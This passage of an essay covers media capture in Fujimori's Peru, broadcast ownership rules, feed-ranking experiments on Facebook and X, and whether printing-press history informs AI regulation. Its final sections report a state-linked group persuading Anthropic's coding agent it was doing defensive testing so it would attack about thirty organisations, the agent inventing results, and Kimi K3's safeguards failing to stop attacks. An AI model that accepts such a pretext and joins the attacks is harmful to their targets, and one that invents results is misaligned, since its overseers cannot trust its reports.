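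Part of the difference in price comes from bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, which left Montesinos 69 opposition members to choose from. If one asked for too much, he could try another. He paid twelve to join Fujimori's party and five more to stay in their own parties and inform for him. He couldn't replace a television channel in the same way. A single channel he hadn't silenced could still have broadcast a scandal to millions of people, so each owner could demand a large share of what complete silence was worth to him.

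Television owners were also richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars might not have interested them. McMillan and Zoido accept this as part of the explanation, but note that the channels were deep in debt, which made their owners easier to bribe.

They also think Montesinos had more to fear from television. Citizens are the final check on a government, but a person who protests alone achieves little. Television tells people about an abuse and also lets them know that everyone else has heard, which makes it safer to act. McMillan and Zoido write *V(M, J)* for the value to Montesinos of controlling the media (*M*) and the judges (*J*), where 1 means that he controls them and 0 that he doesn't:

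V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, and V(0, 1) = 0

Controlling the media was useful to him by itself, and also controlling the judges made it more useful. But controlling the judges alone was useless, because television could still expose him.

The size of the bribes alone doesn't prove this, because a valuable judge might still have been cheap to bribe if others could replace him. Other evidence does suggest that television worried Montesinos most. He met the channel owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news, and dismissed the respected newspaper *El Comercio* as unimportant because it printed only 80,000 copies. At one of his meetings a general said, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything."

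But Montesinos did need judges to control television. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million for a veto over his news programmes. In 1997 the channel reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income. The government took away Ivcher's citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who obeyed Montesinos. This provoked protests in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives.

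Montesinos bought every channel except Channel N, a cable service with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, whose owners may have cared too much about their reputation to sell. On 14 September 2000, opposition politicians released a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos told the other channels to play it down, but Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The bigger channels then broadcast it too. Within months, Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

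A small independent outlet was enough in Peru partly because the government was already weak. The economy was doing badly, and a rigged election that spring had brought protesters into the streets. In Ukraine the same year, secret recordings caught President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands demonstrated, but he stayed in office.

### Limits on who can own stations

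Governments license broadcasters because stations that share a frequency interfere with each other. A broadcasting licence usually covers the whole station, whereas early printing licensers approved each text. Many democracies have also used licences to limit how much one owner can control.

In 1941 the US Federal Communications Commission moved to stop any company from running two national radio networks. NBC, which ran two of the four, fought the rules and lost in the Supreme Court in 1943. It sold one of its networks, which became ABC. Later rules limited how many stations one company could own, which kept ownership spread out. But most local television stations took their evening programmes from NBC, CBS or ABC, so viewers in different cities often saw the same thing. The limits were also easy to undo. Congress abolished the national cap on radio stations in 1996, and Clear Channel grew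 from about 40 stations to roughly 1,200.

Italy did worse because Silvio Berlusconi was too powerful to regulate. A 1990 law let him keep his three national television channels. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that three channels were too many for one owner, but he kept them, and in 2004 a parliament led by his own coalition loosened the limit on ownership.

Peru's experience also suggests that divided ownership gives most viewers little protection if the government can pay the owners of every widely watched channel. The country's five private broadcast channels had several different owners, and Montesinos paid them all, which left only the small cable service Channel N outside his control. Having several owners did make control more expensive and left more chances for someone to refuse.

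### Public broadcasters at arm's length

An arm's-length public broadcaster has public funding but its own managers, and ministers do not decide what it reports. The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) took this form in 1927, under a royal charter and funded by a fee from households that owned a radio. It was far more independent than a state station, though governments still appointed its governors and set the fee.

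Its first general manager, John Reith, had already learned how fragile this independence could be. During the general strike of 1926, some ministers wanted to take over the BBC, then still a private company. Reith avoided a takeover, but kept the Labour opposition leader off the air. He wrote in his diary that the government "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial". The BBC also had a monopoly on broadcasting in Britain. In the 1930s Winston Churchill, then out of government, complained that it rarely let him speak on India or foreign policy. In 1954, while Churchill was prime minister, Parliament ended the BBC's monopoly on television by allowing a commercial channel.

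West Germany's broadcasting system was a response to Nazi control of radio. The Allied occupiers set up regional broadcasters, supervised by councils with members from churches, unions and other groups. When Chancellor Konrad Adenauer tried to create a television company under federal control, the Constitutional Court stopped him in 1961. Political parties still gained influence through the councils, and in 2014 the court ruled that politicians and officials could hold no more than a third of the council seats at ZDF, a national channel.

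These protections depend on courts and on laws that a parliamentary majority can change. Soon after winning Poland's 2015 election, the Law and Justice party passed a law that let a minister appoint the heads of public television and radio. The broadcaster then reliably supported the government. The new government that took office in 2023 dismissed the managers and put the company into liquidation, which critics argued was illegal.

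### Opening up the Associated Press

The AP kept its control over membership long after Western Union's dominance of the wires faded. In 1900 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the AP had to supply news to any paper willing to pay, so the AP dissolved its Illinois company and reorganised in New York. By the 1940s it had more than 1,200 member newspapers.

Members could not sell the AP's news to outsiders. A newspaper that would compete with a member in the same city could join only if it won a majority vote of the whole membership and paid a large fee, unless that member waived these requirements. The *Chicago Sun*, founded in 1941, faced a fee of about $334,000 and opposition from its rival, the *Chicago Tribune*. The *Sun* failed to get in, and the government sued the AP under competition law.

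In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against the AP by five votes to three. The AP argued that newspapers could buy from other agencies and that the Constitution protected the press from government interference. Justice Hugo Black replied that the constitutional freedom to publish did not include the "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing". The agreement to exclude competitors was itself illegal, so the court did not need to find that the AP was a monopoly. The dissenters worried that the government would gain too much power over the press.

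The ruling stopped the AP from considering whether an applicant would compete with its members, and the *Sun* got in. The AP still didn't have to admit everyone, and the ruling didn't make newspapers cheaper to run. Over the following decades, more American cities came to have only one daily. Readers there often got their national and foreign news from the AP, and opening its membership had made more newspapers depend on the same reports.

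## What does social media show about private control over what people see?

Facebook's software chooses and orders posts separately for each user, so two people who open it at the same moment see different posts, whereas readers of the same newspaper could compare their copies. The owner can change how the software works for everybody without telling anyone. Researchers have tested how such changes affect people's politics, with results ranging from no detectable effect to shifts of several percentage points.

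### How a ranking algorithm chooses posts

Early social networks showed the newest posts first. Most now rank posts by how likely each user is to respond to them. The software first gathers candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates the chance that this user will like, repost or reply to each one. The software multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

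score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

When X, formerly Twitter, published part of its code in 2023, a like was weighted 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and gives a second post 4% and 3%. Counting only those two actions, the first post scores 0.185 and the second 0.425, so the second appears higher. If an engineer cut the weight of a reply to 1, the scores would become 0.06 and 0.05, and the first post would appear higher.

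A user would be unlikely to notice that edit. The news and her own clicks already change her feed every time she opens it, and she has no unaltered version to compare it with. Companies also test changes on a fraction of their users. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that platforms don't have to register major changes to their algorithms. X and Reddit have also made it harder for researchers to get data. The code that X published left out the trained model and the users' data, so nobody outside the company could reproduce a real feed.

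### A reminder to vote

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a message at the top of the feeds of about 60 million American adults. It encouraged them to vote and showed the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 other users saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message.

In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Users who saw a message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw no message. The message without faces made no difference.

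The researchers estimate that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends, or 0.14% of the voting-age population in total. The figure for close friends is less certain. Each close friend who saw the message made a user an estimated 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote, but chance alone could easily have produced an apparent effect of up to 0.17 points. However, *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, which again found that the message increased voting.

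Facebook showed the message to nearly everyone. A company that showed it only to one party's supporters could change the result of a very close election. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called this possibility "digital gerrymandering" in 2014. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If the message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, showing it to about 138,000 of Al Gore's supporters would have produced that many extra votes for him. Nobody has shown that Facebook did this, but few outsiders could have found out.

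### The emotional contagion study

In January 2012 Facebook ran a week-long experiment on 689,003 users. It hid some of their friends' posts that contained positive words from one group, and some that contained negative words from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers from Cornell University published the results in 2014. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by only 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had similarly small effects in the opposite direction.

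The experiment shows that a feed can affect how people write. It is weaker evidence about how they feel, since users may have matched their friends' tone without any change in mood.

Public anger was mostly about consent. The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts, though that policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the study fell outside its rules because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research, but he was still concerned that it might not have properly obtained consent or let people opt out.

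National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* noted that users had not knowingly joined the voting experiment either. The public learned about both experiments because researchers published them, but a company that wanted to influence an election would have no reason to do so.

### The 2020 election experiments

For the 2020 presidential election, Meta, then called Facebook, let a team that included outside academics alter the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports what happened when the team removed political advertisements. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed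 posts from sources that had repeatedly published falsehoods. In a fourth experiment, the team paid people to leave the platforms.

| Change | Users | Length | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | about 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | three months | none detected on attitudes or polarisation |
| No political ads | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | six weeks | none detected on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or views of candidates |
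| No posts from repeat publishers of falsehoods | nearly 16,000 | three months | none detected on ten outcomes |
| Account deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram | six weeks, against one week for the comparison group | lower reported support for Trump among Facebook users, but short of the study's own threshold for significance |

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But after three months their opinions were about the same as everyone else's.

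Removing the untrustworthy sources was a much smaller change. They supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, so the experiment removed about three posts in 250 each day. Nearly 80% of the exposure was concentrated among 23% of users. In University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu adds that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it twice. The experiment found no effect among the heaviest consumers of this content either, though its estimates for them are less precise.

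In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues raised a more serious criticism. Guess and colleagues had reported that Facebook's ordinary, ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. They did not mention that Facebook had made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed around the 2020 election, intended to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after election day, so the emergency changes may explain a good part of the difference between the feeds. They caution that the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and cover slightly different dates.

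This criticism mainly weakens the idea that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding about opinions less, although that finding must now be read as a comparison with an unusually cautious feed. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Wagner had already called the arrangement "independence by permission" because Meta controlled the data and the tools.

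### Newer experiments on X

Researchers ran two later experiments on X without the platform's permission. Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues published the first in *Science* in 2025. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 Americans installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. After ten days, feelings toward the other party had warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale in the first group and cooled by about the same amount in the second.

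The other experiment tested X's own algorithm. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users in the summer of 2023 to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either chronological or ranked. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

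| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

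The researchers also found that the ranked feed showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Some people who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, whose posts would then have appeared in their chronological feed too. Switching the algorithm off therefore doesn't return people to the feed they would have had without it.

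The results for switching on the algorithmic feed come from only about 1,200 people, who had chosen the chronological feed and may differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture. The study also relied on most participants to report whether they had stuck to their assigned feed. The effect on opinions overall, about an eighth of a standard deviation, is modest, but it came from the default setting of a real platform.

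### Musk's control of X

X's conservative tilt may have arisen without an order from its owner. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, but Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. Software that promotes posts with many replies and reposts may favour activists over newspapers without anybody planning it.

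There is more direct evidence that Musk has used the platform for his own purposes. In February 2023, his post about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden. According to the newsletter Platformer, around 80 engineers then worked on the problem, and the company multiplied the ranking of Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. That August, *The Washington Post* found that X was adding a delay of about five seconds to links to *The New York Times*, Reuters and several competing social networks. X began removing the delay the same day. Anyone could confirm the delay by timing it, whereas outsiders can rarely confirm a change in ranking.

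Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic looked for such a change in 2024. They compared the reach of Musk's posts with that of other prominent political accounts before and after 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. Views of his posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, well above the increases for the other accounts. X may have changed its algorithm in his favour, or people may have paid him more attention because a gunman had tried to kill Trump that day and Musk's endorsement was news. View counts alone can't separate the two explanations.

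Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara avoided part of this problem by creating 120 accounts on X during the 2024 campaign. Accounts set up with a political leaning mostly saw posts that agreed with it, but the default feed of new accounts leaned right. Users' own interests can't explain that result, since the researchers controlled what the accounts did, but it doesn't show whether anyone at X intended it.

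### Why the results differ

The results depend heavily on what kind of feed users had before. Facebook's users in 2020 had spent years with a ranked feed, which had already influenced which pages and groups they followed. Removing it for three months resembles the half of the X experiment that also found no effect. The effect of introducing an algorithm to new users is now harder to measure, because nearly everyone has already had one.

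Researchers also measured different outcomes. Party loyalty is part of many people's identity and rarely changes within weeks, whereas opinions about a recent criminal case or a foreign war are easier to change. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* gives this as the reason the X study found effects on opinions about issues but not on partisanship. Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility between the parties, but they had chosen posts for that purpose. An owner who set out to produce a particular feeling might therefore achieve more than an algorithm designed only to keep people on the site.

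The X studies lasted ten days and about seven weeks, and the Facebook ones between six weeks and three months, so longer exposure can't explain why the X studies found more. All of these studies were too short to rule out effects that build up over years. Berlusconi's television channels had years to influence Italian voters before he ran for office, and nobody has randomly assigned people to a feed for that long.

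All these experiments also compare people living in the same country at the same time. If politicians write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards angry posts, or newspapers choose stories that will spread, both groups in an experiment are affected, so comparing them does not measure the effect. A null result for individual users therefore leaves open whether a platform has changed a country's politics.

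### Facebook in Myanmar

In Myanmar, Facebook's main failure was neglect. From August 2017 the army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where "for most users, Facebook is the Internet". The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective.

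The investigators themselves reported a post to Facebook four times. It accused a human rights defender of being a "national traitor" for cooperating with them, and commenters called for his death. Each time, Facebook replied that the post broke none of its rules. Facebook removed it several weeks later, after the investigators went through a personal contact there. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two of the people checking posts for the company spoke Burmese.

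Facebook then commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR and published it in November 2018. BSR concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook accepted this. It had already banned the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, that August, a year after the killings began.

Neither inquiry measured how much of the violence Facebook caused. Rwanda's hills had made it possible to compare villages with and without hate radio, but Facebook reached everyone with a phone signal. The company told the mission that it could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar, and the mission called for an independent investigation of the link to violence. The inquiries do establish that a foreign company had become the country's main source of news while having very few staff who could read it.

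### What Chinese students did with an uncensored internet

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Yuyu Chen and David Yang, 2019) tested whether giving people another channel helps when they depend on a controlled one. Chen and Yang studied about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of the students a free tool for getting past China's internet controls and followed them for 18 months.

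Nearly half of the students never used their access. Those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites, and access alone had no measurable effect on what students knew or believed about politics.

Another group got the tool and four months of encouragement, including payment for correct answers to quizzes based on the Chinese-language site of *The New York Times*. These students began reading foreign news and continued after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and grew more pessimistic about the economy. More of them said they planned to leave China. This suggests that the students had underestimated how much they would value the news, and that censorship had worked partly by keeping them from discovering this.

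The participants attended elite universities, where those most eager for foreign news may already have had a way around the controls. People can also react differently when they lose something they already use. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, and William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that many users got past the block and then joined other forbidden sites, including Twitter and Facebook. A controller may therefore meet less resistance by never offering an alternative than by taking one away.

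### Europe's transparency rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to let outsiders see more of what platforms do. The largest platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. They must also keep a public archive of advertisements, give approved researchers access to data, and assess and reduce the risks they create, including to elections. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

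The right to switch to another feed may achieve less than expected. In the X experiment, three-quarters of users were on the ranked feed, the default, and leaving it did not change their opinions. Giving researchers access to data could achieve more, because they would then have a chance of noticing when a company changes its ranking.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act. It found that X had sold "verified" badges without properly checking buyers' identities, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The case did not cover which political posts X promotes. A separate investigation of X's recommendation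 system had not led to a fine by early December 2026.

By then, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission had reached preliminary findings against companies in 20 cases but had fined only three companies, X and the online retailers Temu and AliExpress. Critics call this too timid. The Commission answers that its decisions must survive in court and that it would rather improve services than punish companies.

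The European Commission has had some success in regulating Meta. Under commitments that became binding in November 2026, Meta must let users reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* adds that the Commission is still investigating how visible Meta makes political content, in proceedings that began in April 2024. In December the Commission also issued a preliminary finding that Meta does too little about fraudulent advertisements, which Meta rejects, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026).

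These cases take longer than elections. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after officials reported a disinformation campaign on TikTok in favour of the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok that month. A Commission spokesman said that one aim was to ensure that no technology executive had interfered in an election because of personal preferences (Dumitrescu, *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*). Two years later the Commission had not fined TikTok.

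### TikTok's new American owners

In 2024 the US Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of the American business. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the concern about data. President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it while his administration arranged a sale.

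The TikTok deal closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9% of a new joint venture, and the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX took 15% each, according to TechRadar's *TikTok is on the hunt for a huge compute capacity upgrade*. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and that Oracle would host the algorithm. The venture also took charge of content moderation, while ByteDance kept the operations that bring in revenue, according to Jain's *Meta's TikTok Threat Just Became Bigger Than Oracle*.

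The separation remains incomplete. In October 2026 Politico reported that TikTok's American staff still worked with ByteDance's teams abroad on new features and moderation, using ByteDance's messaging service. MeNow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) notes that Politico's investigation presented no proof that Chinese authorities were seeing American users' data or controlling recommendations.

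The sale may also have replaced one political risk with another. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump, and Techdirt, the blog of Masnick, Bode and Gellis, says the deal handed control to the president's friends. Within days of the handover, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of the administration. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor announced an inquiry. Either a power failure or a change of policy would explain the timing, and users could not tell from their own feeds which it was.

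## How far do these precedents carry over to AI?

Someone who gets an odd answer from an AI assistant is in much the same position as a TikTok user wondering about a missing video. In most other ways, AI has little in common with a video app, and even less with a printing press. The press is still a popular precedent in debates about AI, usually among people who oppose restricting it.

### Who compares AI to the printing press

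In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard opposed a proposal to license the development of the most powerful models. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, whether a computer, a pen or an AI model, impossible to misuse. A regulator who insisted on safety would therefore have to keep the full models inside a few companies and let everyone else use a restricted service. Those companies could use their models to build better ones, which would widen their lead over everyone else. Others would try to steal the weights, which are trivial to copy, so under licensing criminals could still get powerful AI that the public could not.

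Howard's own comparison is with the Enlightenment, when, he says, societies that had reserved education and power for an elite began to trust ordinary people with both. He calls a reversal of this change "Dislightenment." He mentions the printing press only in a passage he quotes from the policy analysts Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro, who list it among inventions that caused a panic but that policymakers did little to restrict.

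For printing, that is wrong, as the Stationers' charter and the Index show. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, instead describes how the Catholic Church hailed printing as a "divine art" and then restricted it once reformers had learned to use it, and how the English Crown did much the same. He treats this as an early case of a pattern that later produced scares about novels, magazines and comic books, and concludes that existing law on fraud, contracts and injury can mostly deal with AI. Grady and Castro also want lawmakers to hold off, but they start from the opposite account of what happened, so the history can't be what supports that advice.

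Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, has made the comparison repeatedly. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). In June 2026 he likened a US Commerce Department order to banning the printing press (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). In a speech to a United Nations conference, LeCun called limits on access for security reasons "medieval obscurantism" (transcribed in Belshaw, *On the importance of Open Source AI*, 2026).

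In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun said that the Church and the Ottoman Empire resisted printing, but that it still brought mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. The evidence for an Ottoman ban is very weak. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, distinguish between the effects a technology has wherever people use it and those that depend on circumstances. Presses everywhere produced identical copies, but the split in the Church also required Bible translators and princes willing to protect the reformers. Wide access to AI could likewise have quite different effects in different countries.

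LeCun's better argument is that people need many AI assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers. His remedy is Project Tapestry, in which institutions around the world would jointly train one open model and each would adapt it for its own public. That would spread control over how the assistants behave. But every assistant would start from the same model and might inherit the same faults, much as American newspapers with different owners printed the same Associated Press reports.

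### What Cinar takes from English printing law

In *Understanding technology regulation through history* (2025), Ali Cinar, a legal researcher at McGill University, studies English printing law from the 1470s to 1710 to ask how, rather than whether, to regulate a technology. Cinar finds four patterns. Officials supported the press until it threatened them. The rules came out of dealings between interest groups. Once those groups had formed an alliance, as the Crown and the Stationers did, only a disruptive outside event corrected the results. Economic power influenced the content of the rules more than anything else did.

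*What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (McGill University, 2025) compares the influence of today's technology companies with that of the powerful interests around the press. It concludes that people without money and a direct stake in the technology had little influence over the rules, and that preventing monopoly and censorship required a diverse range of groups to take part. It calls for a broad range of people to help regulate AI.

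The two lessons are hard to combine. If only the rich and directly involved had any influence, including readers and poor printers in decisions would not have helped them much. English licensing ended when powerful groups stopped agreeing with one another, and a regulator cannot create that kind of disagreement by consulting more people. Venice supports Cinar better, since organised opposition from its printers helped to get the 1549 list withdrawn, but those printers had money and a direct interest in the outcome. Cinar calls the history a "heuristic lens" and warns that AI has no direct parallel in scale, speed or complexity.

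### Press and model compared

| Feature | Printing press | Frontier AI | Closer precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | One merchant could finance a workshop | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more per training run | A national telegraph network |
| Ease of copying | Any printer could reset a rival's book | Anyone can copy open weights, but users of a hosted service never get the weights | Encryption software for open weights, the telegraph for hosted services |
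| Visibility of manipulation | Readers could compare copies | Each user gets a private answer | Social media feeds |
| Dependence on human enforcers | Heavy | Lower, and falling | None |
| Foreign alternatives | Presses in many independent states | Mostly Chinese open-weight models | Satellite navigation |
| Informs or acts | Informs | Does both | None |

Johannes Gutenberg borrowed 800 guilders from the merchant Johann Fust in 1450 and about as much again two years later. The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment* recounts that he put up his equipment as security, and that Fust sued and took it in 1455. Who could pay is a more useful comparison than the sum in today's dollars. One rich man financed the invention, but later printers didn't have to invent anything, and by 1500 about 250 European towns had had a press.

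OpenAI's training run for GPT-2, released in 2019, cost about $50,000, according to Epoch AI estimates quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The same estimates put GPT-3 at $2.1 million a year later and GPT-4, released in 2023, at $41 million. Howard put GPT-4 at around $100 million. Part of that gap may come from different methods, because *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that estimates based on renting chips are about twice as high as those based on owning them.

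Cottier and colleagues also found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Growth may since have slowed a little. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that by July 2026 the most expensive known run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. That works out at about $400 million, with costs doubling every year. But Epoch's data cover only some models, and a scenario in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026. All these figures leave out the experiments and abandoned models that come before the final run. As Denain and Wu point out, these make the full cost much higher.

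In 2023 Howard could reasonably say that any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford its own frontier model. By his figure, the smallest of them had annual revenue of $7 billion, so a model costing $100 million would have taken 1.4% of a year's revenue, while one costing $1.5 billion would take 21%.

Catching up with an older model is much cheaper. In the same scenario, the cost of retraining open models to match the previous frontier falls from tens of millions of dollars to a few million. But a cheap model is usually weaker, unlike a cheap press in 1500, which could print the same text as an expensive one.

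How easy a model is to copy depends on how its developer releases it. Anthropic could switch Fable off because its customers, like Western Union's, had access only to a service and never held a copy of the model. The Crown could not remove a pamphlet from every house in England. An open-weight model is closer to the pamphlet because people can keep their own copies, but running one can require expensive hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in July 2026, consists of 2.8 trillion numbers. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars, an amount a university could afford but most households couldn't.

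Besides privacy, another reason manipulation is harder to see in an AI model than in print is that the model blends its sources before it writes anything. A library catalogue or a search engine points to a source that the reader can inspect, and an encyclopedia has editors who can answer for it. Qadri and colleagues observe that hiding where a claim came from used to take work, such as censorship or destroying records, but happens by default with language models. They accept that this may be partly a choice, since developers could publish their training data and invest more in understanding their models. Adding citations helps, though the user still reads the model's version first.

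The largest difference is that AI can act, and we can learn nothing about that from the history of printing. LeCun says language models spread knowledge and don't generate it, which would make them quite like a press, although he allows that they can invent a little in coding and mathematics. Underwood describes a related view, held by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and others, that AI is a "cultural technology" comparable to libraries, printing and language. That description fits a chatbot summarising a book much better than it fits the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had the company's coding agent attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only a few points.

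### Would the old limits still work?

Forbidden books circulated in Europe because no censor controlled all of it. Software crosses borders at least as easily. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely given up the restrictions by 2000. Satellite navigation also spread, but for a different reason. The mere possibility that Washington might cut off GPS led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski use both cases to argue that restricting frontier AI will push other countries towards substitutes.

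Substitutes for frontier AI exist, but they are weaker. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, completed it in six or seven. A stolen model also falls behind within months unless the thief can train its successor, whereas a smuggled copy of Galileo's book was as good as one bought in Leiden. And China may stop giving models away. Leakage doesn't depend on any enforcer's conscience, so it would continue even if human censors were replaced, but only as long as at least one country with enough chips stayed outside the controller's reach.

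Past rulers relied on people who could refuse to cooperate, as a London jury did when it acquitted John Lilburne of treason in 1649. A ruler with enough AI would need fewer such people. The East German secret police had about one full-time employee for every 180 citizens. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or roughly one for every 50 to 250 people on Earth. No single body owns all those chips, and their owners have other uses for them. Software can't arrest anyone, but it could do the reading and reporting that used to require many clerks.

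An AI system might also refuse if its developer had trained it to, but present systems are poor at refusing. The spies who used Anthropic's agent in 2025 got it to cooperate by persuading it that it was doing defensive testing, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anthropic's agent also invented results, which people then had to check. Such errors slow a censor down for now, but developers have good reason to fix them.

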